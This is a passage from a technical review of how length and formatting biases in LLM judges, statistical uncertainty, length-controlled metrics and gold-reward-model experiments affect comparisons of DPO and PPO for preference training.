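This is highest when the response has exactly $L$ tokens, where $L$ was 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The judge, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, compared each model with the SFT model on 500 prompts per dataset. The average length in tokens is in brackets.

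| Win rate over the SFT model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward and no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

PPO did about as well with the length formula as with a reward model trained on preferences. So a win rate of 58% or 63% over the SFT model doesn't show that a method has learned much about what people prefer.

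Longer responses did not always win more often. On WebGPT, the length-trained policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while picking the longest of eight ordinary responses gave 141 tokens and won 48%. Dropping the KL penalty also made responses longer on two datasets and lowered the win rate. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out repetitive filler, so the policy has to reach the target length by being more descriptive. That seems plausible, and it means a judge can reward the more descriptive text found in some longer responses without rewarding length itself.

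The WebGPT preference data was only mildly biased towards length, with labellers choosing the longer answer 55.7% of the time. Yet among answers to the same question, the scores of the reward model trained on those labels had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues traced this to training, in which reward models learned little from most pairs and became confident mostly on pairs where the longer answer was preferred. When the team trained a reward model on harmlessness labels instead, its scores did not rise with length, and PPO did not lengthen the outputs. PPO was optimizing the reward model's scores, and nothing in the algorithm itself favours long text.

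### DPO does the same from a small bias in the data

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO does not stay close to the lengths in its data, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Their study is especially useful here because three of its four authors also worked on the original DPO paper, and the dialogue set-up is nearly the same. They trained Pythia-2.8B on HH with the original code and mostly its default settings, and used a similar GPT-4 prompt. They also trained the same model on TL;DR.

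| Dataset | Mean length of preferred responses | Mean length of rejected responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 79.6 tokens | 75.7 | 5% |
| TL;DR | 37.9 tokens | 35.2 | 8% |

DPO learned from these differences of a few tokens to write responses about twice as long on average. The team sampled 256 responses from each model at $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, and lower values gave longer responses.

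The implicit reward helps explain the growth in response length. Park and colleagues found little or no relation between the implicit reward and length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the reward on responses that the trained policy wrote. Someone who checked a DPO model only on held-out preference pairs would therefore have missed the problem.

They also derived a version of DPO that penalizes length. It starts from the usual objective but subtracts $\alpha$ for each token in the response. The same algebra as before then gives a loss with one extra term:

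$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. When the winner is longer, the extra term already accounts for part of the label, so the policy learns less from that pair. At the start of training, the log-ratios are zero. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair whose winner is 20 tokens longer then gets a weight of 0.45 in the update, and one whose winner is 20 tokens shorter gets 0.55. Ordinary DPO would give both 0.5.

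With this penalty, a low-$\beta$ model wrote responses about as long as those from ordinary DPO at a $\beta$ of 0.5, but its win rate was nearly 20% higher on HH and nearly 15% higher on TL;DR. At a fixed $\beta$, adding the penalty made responses much shorter without significantly changing the win rate on either dataset. Much of the extra text from ordinary DPO therefore did not raise its win rate, even though the judge tends to favor long responses.

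In a training run on HH at a $\beta$ of 0.1, the default in the 2023 paper, DPO's replies became almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. The run with a length penalty improved steadily over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, replies little more than half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO gained its early wins by exploiting the judge's preference for length and then failed to learn subtler features. Overfitting could also explain an early peak, but the near-doubling in length at the same point makes their account more likely.

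Any length bias in the judge probably helped DPO in the 2023 dialogue comparison. With the same base model, data and code, DPO produced replies about twice as long as those GPT-4 compared them with. Best-of-128, the stand-in for PPO, may have picked the SFT model's longer replies, but it could not go far beyond that model's usual lengths the way DPO did.

These findings are also consistent with PPO's summaries being longer than DPO's on TL;DR. Rafailov and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.5 for that task, the value at which Park and colleagues got the shortest responses, so they may have avoided most of DPO's lengthening by accident. If the later results carry over to their larger model, a lower $\beta$ with a length penalty would have given a better DPO policy, and the comparison may have understated what DPO could do.

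### The longer arm benefits

A judge biased toward long responses favours whichever algorithm produces longer ones. In 2023 that was apparently PPO on summaries and probably DPO on dialogue. In Ahmadian's experiment with Llama, DPO's replies were more than six times as long as PPO's, so length, as well as the poor PPO run, could explain part of DPO's 30-point lead. To know which way to adjust a result for GPT-4's length bias, a reader needs the average length of each algorithm's responses.

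Some of the preference for length is legitimate. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues divide what a judge rewards into two components. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which does depend on length. A longer reply may deserve to win if it tells the user more, but a summary doesn't deserve to win for asking the same question three times. Instructions like the concise prompt are meant to separate the two by telling the judge what to value, and statistical corrections for length are meant to do so after the judging.

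### What 150 pairs of summaries can show

The human result of 58% is the best evidence that DPO's summaries were better than PPO's, because it compares the two directly and doesn't depend on GPT-4. It comes from 150 random pairs. Two people were supposed to judge each pair, but one volunteer didn't respond, which left 275 judgments, or 272 excluding ties.

The standard error of a win rate $p$ from $n$ independent judgments is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a 58% win rate over 272 judgments, this is 3.0 points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side, from 52% to 64%.

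That interval is slightly too narrow, because two judgments of the same pair aren't fully independent. Two raters who each chose DPO 58% of the time at random would agree on 51% of pairs. The actual raters agreed on 65%, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. About 122 pairs had two judgments, so the effective number of independent judgments is

$$\frac{272^2}{272 + 2\times 122\times 0.28} \approx 217$$

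This gives a standard error of 3.4 points and an interval of roughly 51% to 65%. On this calculation, DPO's lead is probably real, but its size could be anywhere from negligible to substantial.

Differences between raters add further uncertainty, because people vary in how much they value brevity or detail. The 25 volunteers were all current or recent Stanford students or visitors, mostly computer scientists, and each judged 25 pairs. If each volunteer worked on a single match-up, as seems likely from the numbers, the 275 judgments came from only 11 people. If the volunteers' underlying preference for DPO varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval would widen to about 49% to 67%, which includes a tie.

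Raters agreed on only 65% of the pairs that compared DPO's summaries with PPO's, against the 51% expected by chance, so they found it hard to say which were better. They agreed on 87% of the pairs that compared PPO at the two temperatures. PPO almost certainly did much worse at temperature 1, since people preferred its temperature-1 summaries only 17% of the time and GPT-4 preferred them 12% or 13% of the time. The human study therefore supports the claim that PPO is sensitive to temperature much more strongly than the claim that DPO beats PPO at its best.

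If GPT-4 judged the same 150 pairs, the 95% intervals for DPO's win rate are 39% to 55% with the simple prompt and 46% to 62% with the concise one. Both intervals include 50%, so the results don't establish that GPT-4 preferred PPO under the simple prompt or DPO under the concise one.

GPT-4 judged the same summaries under both prompts, so the evidence that changing the prompt had an effect depends on how many verdicts changed. The rise from 47% to 54% is a net shift of 10 or 11 pairs. That would be unlikely to be chance if GPT-4 changed its verdict on fewer than about 29 pairs in total, but could easily be noise if it changed more. Rafailov and colleagues don't report how many verdicts changed, so the argument that length bias helped PPO rests on the SFT comparison and their own reading of the summaries as well as on this shift.

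### The missing sample size behind 61% and 57%

Rafailov and colleagues don't state how many posts they used for the main comparison with human-written summaries, so readers can't calculate its margin of error. If they used 256, the number of samples in the later study by Park and colleagues, the 95% interval would be 55% to 67% for DPO and 51% to 63% for PPO.

If the two win rates came from separate posts, DPO's 4-point lead would have a margin of error of about 8.5 points, and the results would be consistent with anything from a PPO lead of 4.5 points to a DPO lead of 12.5. Using the same posts for both policies reduces the error, since an unusually good reference summary makes both more likely to lose. But with 256 posts, the correlation between the two policies' results would have to exceed about 0.78 for a 4-point lead to be distinguishable from zero, which is implausibly high for two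 different models. With separate posts, a lead of this size would need about 1,200 posts per policy to be just distinguishable from zero, and about 2,400 to have an 80% chance of being detected.

Some of the other results would still hold under the same assumption. DPO's 10-point lead on news articles would have an interval of about 2 to 18 points, and PPO's decline at high temperatures is larger than that lead.

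Errors by the judge make small differences even harder to detect. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), which compared many algorithms on TL;DR and HH, reports 70% accuracy for its own judge. If a judge with that accuracy makes its mistakes at random, a model that should win 60% of comparisons will win only 54%. Random mistakes shrink a lead without reversing it, so using more prompts can compensate for them. But a bias towards length can reverse the result, and using more prompts would then make the wrong result look more certain.

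All of these intervals apply only to the particular policies that Rafailov and colleagues trained, because they account for chance in which posts the judge saw but not for variation between training runs. Given how much Huang's PPO runs varied with the random seed, a second PPO run in 2023 might have scored several points above or below 57%. Judging more posts from the first run would not have revealed this variation.

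## How length-controlled metrics changed the verdict

Researchers can try to correct for a judge's preference for long responses, though they can't remove it by judging more prompts. By 2024 they could compare only responses of similar length, choose a comparison response to match the length of each response, or estimate the effect of length statistically and subtract it. These corrections bear on two claims, that DPO improves on the SFT model it starts from and that DPO beats PPO, but the evidence on the first is much better.

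### Comparing summaries of similar length

Like OpenAI's summarization team in 2020, Huang and colleagues adjusted for length in their TL;DR experiments. Their PPO models beat their SFT models but also wrote longer summaries, so they used the simplest correction and compared win rates among summaries that were equally long relative to the reference. At 6.9 billion parameters, PPO won more often than the SFT model at every length. They did not run this comparison for DPO.

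Controlling for length also changed the conclusion about reward whitening, an optional PPO step that divides the rewards in a batch by their standard deviation. Models trained with whitening had lower win rates, which suggested that it harmed training. But they also wrote shorter summaries, and at equal lengths, models trained with and without whitening did about equally well.

This approach needs enough responses of each length from both models, so it fails if one model nearly always writes more than the other. A crude version can also be gamed. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested a "length-balanced" win rate, which averages a model's results on prompts where its answer is longer than the baseline's and on prompts where it is shorter. When they cut most of a set of bad GPT-4 answers to a few characters, the length-balanced win rate rose by 40.8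 points.

### Matching the baseline's length

AlpacaEval takes a model's answers to 805 instructions and compares them with fixed baseline answers. In the version that uses GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline answers average 363 words, which puts a model that writes short answers at a disadvantage. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write new baseline answers in five length ranges, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a baseline answer in the same length range.

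They used it to test how much of DPO's gain comes from length, with the Tülu 2 models before and after DPO.

| Tülu 2 size | Mean words, SFT → DPO | AlpacaEval win rate | Gain | AdapAlpaca win rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.60% → 8.33% | 4.73 | 5.84% → 9.04% | 3.20 |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.35% → 10.82% | 6.47 | 8.07% → 13.17% | 5.10 |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.34% → 15.67% | 8.33 | 10.94% → 17.90% | 6.96 |

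DPO made the answers about 40% longer. Matching lengths reduced its gain at every size, but between 68% and 84% of the gain in points remained.

Measuring in percentage points slightly overstates how much of DPO's gain survives length matching, because a 5-point gain means more for a model that starts at 4% than for one that starts at 8%. Under the odds formula for win rates against a shared baseline, the AlpacaEval scores imply that the DPO models would win 70% to 73% of direct comparisons with their SFT models, while the AdapAlpaca scores imply 62% to 64%. By this measure, matching lengths removes about 30% to 45% of DPO's margin over an even split. The calculation is rough because AdapAlpaca compares longer answers with longer baselines, so the two models aren't measured against quite the same baseline answers.

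The matching is also loose enough that a 390-word answer can be compared with a 210-word baseline, so some length bias may remain. Even so, DPO seems to have improved the Tülu 2 answers in ways that length doesn't explain.

### The AlpacaEval regression

Dubois and colleagues left the answers alone and corrected the scores. They asked what a model's win rate would have been if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. To estimate this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, the predicted chance that the judge prefers the model's answer is

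$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\big(\Delta/s\big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The model term measures how much better one model is than the other overall. In the length term, $\Delta$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of this difference. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choice. The tanh function levels off at 1, so going from 500 extra words to 1,000 changes the term little. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the $\psi$ coefficients let that difficulty affect the two models differently.

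The length-controlled win rate comes from setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions:

$$100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\Big]$$

Suppose two models are equally good, so the model and instruction terms are zero, but one model's answers are always 0.8 standard deviations longer. If $\phi_{m,b}$ is 0.6, the length term is $0.6\times\tanh(0.8)$, or about 0.4. The model with longer answers then has a raw win rate of $\sigma(0.4)$, about 60%, and a length-controlled win rate of $\sigma(0)$, or 50%.

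Dubois and colleagues first estimate the instruction difficulties from all the models on the leaderboard, then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change existing scores. They also slightly penalize large length coefficients. Without this penalty, a developer could truncate the answers on which a model did badly, and the regression would attribute the losses to length. In their test, truncation raised a GPT-4 score from 3.7% to 25.9% without the penalty and to 12.2% with it.

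The regression can separate length from quality only if the length difference varies. If a model's answers were always about 200 words longer than the baseline's, the length term would be nearly constant, and the regression couldn't distinguish a preference for the model from a preference for longer answers. The penalty would then push most of the effect into the model term, and the score would stay too high.

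### How well the corrected scores track human rankings

Length control made AlpacaEval much harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" compared AlpacaEval scores with rankings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 with length control. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so it could be due to chance. Arena voters may like long answers too, but if the improvement is real, it suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favors them more than the voters do. A correlation across models as different as Falcon-7B and GPT-4 is weaker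 evidence of whether the metric can rank two policies trained from the same SFT model.

Length control changed some rankings a great deal. A Mistral model that Snorkel had trained with DPO, answering with best-of-16 sampling, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%, but its answers were almost twice as long as Claude's. With length control, its win rate fell to 30.0% and Claude 3 Opus's rose to 40.4%. The comparison therefore no longer supported the claim that DPO could bring a small open model past a leading commercial one.

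### DPO against its own starting model

Several papers give raw and length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as baseline and judge, for a DPO model and the model it started from. Among them, *AlphaDPO* (2024) and *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) propose variants of DPO and compare them with ordinary DPO. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) also trained a PPO model in *DPO Meets PPO*.

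| Source | Starting model | Raw win rate, before → after DPO | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AlphaDPO* | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 23.6% → 38.1% | 24.0% → 40.2% |
| *AlphaDPO* | Mistral 7B Instruct | 15.4% → 17.9% | 19.0% → 20.3% |
| *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39.1% → 37.4% | 40.1% → 40.3% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 8.6% → 12.2% | 13.2% → 17.4% |

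The two Llama 3 Instruct rows start from very different scores for a model of the same name, so only the differences within each row mean much. Length control slightly increased DPO's gain in the first and last rows and halved the already small gain on Mistral. In the third row, DPO made answers shorter, and length control turned a small raw loss into a tie. So DPO's gain over its starting model is usually more than a length effect, but its size depends heavily on the model and the training run.

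Length control can greatly lower a model's score without much changing its lead over another model. *MaPPO* (2025) describes a variant of DPO, despite its name, and compares it with iterative DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Length control cut the iterative DPO model's win rate from 57.0% to 33.8%, but the variant's lead only went from 5.1 points to 5.3 because both models wrote very long answers of similar length.

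### DPO and PPO scored both ways

Most of these scores are irrelevant to whether DPO beats PPO, but those from the Zhong experiments are relevant because the team trained with both methods on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT model. The reward model for PPO had 8 billion parameters, the same as the policy. Besides AlpacaEval 2, the team used Arena-Hard, which has harder user prompts and also uses a language model as judge. Its style-controlled score adjusts for formatting as well as length. The table includes TDPO, a variant of DPO that works token by token.

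| Score | SFT | DPO | TDPO | PPO | PPO's lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 8.58% | 12.23% | 11.97% | 12.89% | 0.66 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 13.22% | 17.40% | 20.13% | 19.47% | 2.07 |
| Arena-Hard, raw | 8.9% | 13.8% | 12.3% | 15.6% | 1.8 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 9.2% | 13.2% | 13.2% | 16.2% | 3.0 |

PPO is ahead of DPO on all four scores, and its lead grows on both benchmarks when length is controlled for. If PPO had been winning by writing longer answers, the lead should have shrunk. The larger correction for PPO suggests that its answers were shorter than DPO's or that its wins depended less on length, but the paper doesn't give average lengths with these scores.

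The leads are small, and the scores have no error bars. With 805 prompts, the margin of error for the difference between two win rates at this level is between 3 and 4 points if the results are independent. Using the same prompts for both models reduces that margin, though probably not enough to make a lead of 0.66 meaningful. But both DPO and PPO were baselines for a new method that combines them, so Zhong and colleagues had no obvious reason to favour either. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also found PPO ahead on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, by 3.4 points on average.

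Length control sometimes reverses the ranking of two methods. TDPO scores below PPO on raw AlpacaEval but slightly above it when length is controlled. With Mistral in the *AlphaDPO* experiments, the offline method KTO beats DPO by 2.4 points on the raw score but loses by 0.9 on the length-controlled one. Both reversals are modest and involve models with similar scores, as one would expect.

The published numbers are not enough to apply the regression to the 2023 results. PPO probably produced the longer summaries and DPO the longer dialogue replies, so a correction would probably widen DPO's lead on TL;DR and lower its score on dialogue. Length bias is therefore a poor explanation for why DPO won on summaries in 2023 and PPO did better in later work.

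### When the correction removes too much

Length control assumes that readers want to compare answers as if they were equally long. When the extra length is useful, the regression may count part of a real improvement as length bias. If half of the 0.4 length term in the worked example reflects useful information, the fair win rate is $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%, halfway between the raw and controlled scores.

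When Hu and colleagues pasted three copies of the same GPT-4 answer together, the result lost to the single copy more often than it won, so extra words alone did not help. They argue that correcting for length after the judging is unreliable. To test this, they had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval instructions under three prompts, and had both people and GPT-4 judge the answers. The "quality enhancement" prompt asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

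| Prompt | People, usual baseline | GPT-4, raw | GPT-4, length-controlled | People, matched baseline | GPT-4, matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Against the usual baseline, raw win rates differ from the human votes by 3 to 5 points, and length-controlled win rates differ by 7 to 24. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence against length control, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. The voters saw answers of different lengths, while the controlled score estimates the win rate if the lengths were equal. Human votes against the matched baseline are a better test.

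By that standard, the regression misses by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. These errors are smaller, but all are over-corrections, with the concise answers scored too high and the two longer sets too low. The largest error is for the quality-enhancement prompt, whose controlled score suggests that it did nothing for GPT-4's answers, yet people preferred those answers 59% of the time at similar lengths. The test is imperfect because the matched baselines are different texts that GPT-4 wrote to a word limit. It is also an extreme case because the prompts deliberately changed length and detail, whereas two policies trained on the same preferences will usually differ less.

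Over-correcting for length could lower DPO's scores. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports a surprisingly low AlpacaEval 2 score for a model trained with DPO on GPT-4o's preferences. Its answers were about 200 characters longer than those of a model trained on a simpler signal, and the paper suggests that the length correction caused the low score. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether the correction properly discounted padding or penalized useful text.

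### Lists, bold text and emojis

Judges also reward superficial features other than length. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took responses that contained a feature, removed it, and asked judges to choose between the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with links 87.3%, the one with emojis 86.8% and the one with a list 75.8%. A judge that ignored formatting would choose each of these versions about 50% of the time.

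Some of GPT-4's preference for formatting is defensible, since a list can make instructions easier to follow. People also seem to like bold text and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4 does, and they don't share its preference for emojis and links. The human evidence is weaker because it comes from existing preference data, where a response with bold text may also have been better written. Correcting for length does little about these preferences, since bolding a phrase barely lengthens an answer.

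Format bias could favour PPO in particular. Zhang and colleagues biased a reward model towards bold text and lists by adding a few pairs that favoured this formatting to its training data. They used the model for ordinary offline DPO, iterative DPO and PPO, with the same number of reward-model queries in the offline and iterative DPO runs. Both online methods learned to favour the formatting more strongly than offline DPO did. This makes sense, because an online policy can produce bold text during training, receive a higher score for it and learn to use more of it. However, PPO's KL coefficient was 0.01 and DPO's was 0.1, and iterative DPO moved its reference model after each round. The online policies therefore had more freedom to drift, which could account for part of the difference.

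Researchers can control for formatting the same way they control for length, by adding terms for it to the regression and setting them to zero. In the Zhong experiments, this style control widened PPO's lead on Arena-Hard from 1.8 points to 3.0, so bold text and lists probably don't explain that lead. Style control didn't remove DPO's gains over its starting models either. With Mistral in the *AlphaDPO* experiments, it added about 5.5 points to the Arena-Hard scores of both the SFT and DPO models, so the tiny gap between them barely changed. With Llama, DPO's gain rose from 8.8 points to 9.8.

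Formatting may matter more when the models come from different developers. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight models with a standard reward model and then with one trained to ignore bold text and lists. In the second ranking, all four models in the Llama family fell, and the Claude and GPT-4 models rose. Two policies trained from one SFT model start with the same formatting tendencies, so the correction has less to change.

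Length control is now routine in work on DPO, but style control is less consistent. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) treats the length-controlled win rate as its main result. *AdaDPO* (2026) reports it for AlpacaEval 2 but gives only raw scores for Arena-Hard. It explains that Arena-Hard has no length-controlled metric, although *AlphaDPO* had published both length- and style-controlled scores for that benchmark. *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports raw and length-controlled win rates side by side. Reporting both is most useful to a reader comparing two algorithms, because a result that holds under both doesn't depend on whether the extra length was padding or information.

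## What experiments with a gold reward model showed

Length control corrects for a judge's bias after it has scored the outputs. Some researchers avoid the problem by choosing a judge in advance, called a gold reward model, and treating its preferences as the truth. This model labels the training pairs and also scores the finished policies, so DPO and PPO both learn from the same preferences used to evaluate them.

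### The procedure

A comparison of DPO with an online method takes four steps:

1. Train a large reward model on human preferences and freeze it. This is the gold reward model.
2. Use it to label pairs of responses.
3. Give the labelled pairs to both arms. DPO trains on them directly. The online arm first trains a proxy reward model on them, usually a smaller one, and then trains a policy to score well with the proxy. It never sees the gold model's scores.
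4. Save copies of each policy during training, measure their gold score and their KL divergence from the reference model, and plot one against the other.

The proxy is an imperfect copy of the gold model, so a policy can raise its proxy score by exploiting the proxy's mistakes. The result is over-optimization, in which the gold score typically rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps going up. DPO has no proxy reward model, but its gold score can follow the same pattern, because a limited set of preference pairs is also an imperfect guide to how the gold model ranks responses.

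The procedure solves three problems from the earlier comparisons. Researchers can measure the true preference, which they can't do when it is defined as what people want. The judge's verdicts don't depend on prompt wording, whereas GPT-4's verdicts on summaries did in 2023. DPO and PPO also get the same labels. The IMDb experiment in the DPO paper already had a known reward, though a much simpler one.

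A gold reward model can't make up for a badly tuned PPO run, and a result on summarization may not hold for other tasks. The preference pairs can still come from a model unlike the policy. Researchers also have to choose the size of the proxy reward model, and a better proxy helps only the online method.

### Where the curves come from

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) developed this set-up at OpenAI before DPO existed. The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, the company's early project on instruction following, and it labelled 100,000 pairs. The researchers held out a tenth of the pairs and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy using PPO or best-of-N.

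With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ is the rate of improvement without over-optimization, and $b$ is the strength of over-optimization. The best-of-N formula was chosen using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$.

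The PPO formula peaks where its derivative is zero, at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and the gold score there is $b\,d$. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4. If a better proxy lowers $b$ to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and moves to a KL divergence of 20. In the experiments, larger proxies did lower $b$ for PPO, while $a$ stayed about the same. If a study uses a small proxy, PPO's gold score will therefore peak at a lower value and a smaller KL divergence, however well the team has tuned PPO. Reward models of every size also did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs.

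PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score. But when Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked similar, and PPO reached a higher peak gold score. The DPO paper used best-of-128 in place of PPO for its dialogue task. If the same pattern held there, best-of-128 understated what a good PPO run could have achieved.

Because the two methods use KL so differently, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how much two algorithms have optimized. A policy can drift without any change in quality, as in the made-up example from the discussion of IMDb, so an algorithm that scores lower at the same KL divergence may only have drifted more in harmless ways. Comparing peak gold scores avoids this problem, and users care about the quality of a response, not its KL divergence. But a developer without a gold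 model can't tell exactly when to stop training, so the peak is somewhat optimistic for every method.

They ran PPO mostly with default settings. In one experiment they varied the KL penalty and found that it had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, so they set it to zero everywhere else. They suspect this finding depends on the hyperparameters. The curves therefore describe one way of running PPO, without the KL penalty that is usually used.

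Researchers still use this set-up. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They optimized with best-of-N and with policy tilting, which reweights the reference model's responses according to their reward. They derived an upper bound on performance that accounts for both the amount of preference data and the KL divergence, and the law based on it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Researchers can use the law to help judge whether a proxy had enough data, but not to rank DPO against PPO.

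### A tie in AlpacaFarm

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to instruction following in *AlpacaFarm* and included both DPO and PPO. They used 13 simulated annotators instead of a gold reward model. Each was a prompted OpenAI model, and the prompts and models varied to imitate disagreement between people. The same annotators labelled the training pairs and judged the results. For training, the team also flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate people's inconsistency.

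Every method started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, and learned from pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions. The table gives win rates against an OpenAI model, Davinci003, on 805 instructions. For the last column, people supplied the training labels and judged the results.

| Method | Simulated annotators | People |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
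| DPO | 46.8% | not run |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| SFT model | 36.7% | 44.3% |

DPO and PPO tied. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the data are consistent with either method leading by up to about 5 points. This result, from the same year as the DPO paper, is good evidence against a large gap at this scale.

PPO had some advantages in this comparison. It trained on 20,000 extra unlabeled instructions, and Dubois and colleagues tuned it carefully, using batches of 512 and a critic that started from the reward model. The best PPO policy came from step 40 of 390, so the full run would have given a worse result. DPO trained for one epoch with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, ten times the rate in the DPO paper. DPO did as well as PPO, which makes it an exception to Dubois and colleagues' conclusion that methods which learn directly from pairs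 do not perform well. The conclusion does hold for the two simpler methods they tried.

PPO more than doubled the average length of the SFT model's outputs. The simulated annotators preferred the longer of two outputs 64% of the time, and people 62%. Some of PPO's gain may therefore come from length. The same may be true of DPO, but the published length analysis doesn't cover it.

### Online against offline training with one loss

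Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough experiment of this kind in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used four datasets: the human comparisons behind TL;DR, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and votes from Chatbot Arena. For each dataset, an 11-billion-parameter gold model relabelled the pairs. The policies and the proxy each had 770 million parameters.

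Neither arm used PPO. Both used IPO, short for Identity Preference Optimization, which is closely related to DPO. In the earlier notation, its loss for one pair is

$$\Big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2$$

DPO's loss always falls when the gap between winner and loser widens, while IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap, which is 5 nats at a $\beta$ of 0.1. The offline arm trained on the gold-labelled pairs. In the online arm, the current policy wrote both responses and the proxy chose the winner. Tang and colleagues avoided PPO because it has no obvious offline version and would have added the problems of training a critic. Their study therefore isolates the effect of online sampling but doesn't rank PPO against DPO, since PPO differs from DPO in its loss and its critic as well as its data.

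Online training had a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and it generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence. The difference in peaks was larger on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two datasets. Gao's warning about KL divergence matters less here because both arms used the same loss, and because online training also did better when compared by peak win rate.

The offline arm had more chances to find a good setting. Its results pool runs with three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two training lengths, while the online arm used one configuration throughout. However, earlier work had already tuned that configuration extensively on the summarization task. Tang and colleagues used only prompts from the training sets, so their results don't show how either arm would do on new ones.

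### Which explanations survived

Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations for the gap.

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied responses | Train offline on all the pairs from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The offline pairs contain poor responses | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Slightly better than the SFT model |
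| Offline policies are worse at ranking responses | Compare each policy's ranking accuracy with its win rate | The proxy ranked better than the policies, but a policy's accuracy didn't predict its win rate |
| The loss contrasts two responses when it should imitate the better one | Fine-tune on the winner of each pair, online and offline | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policies are too small | Train policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

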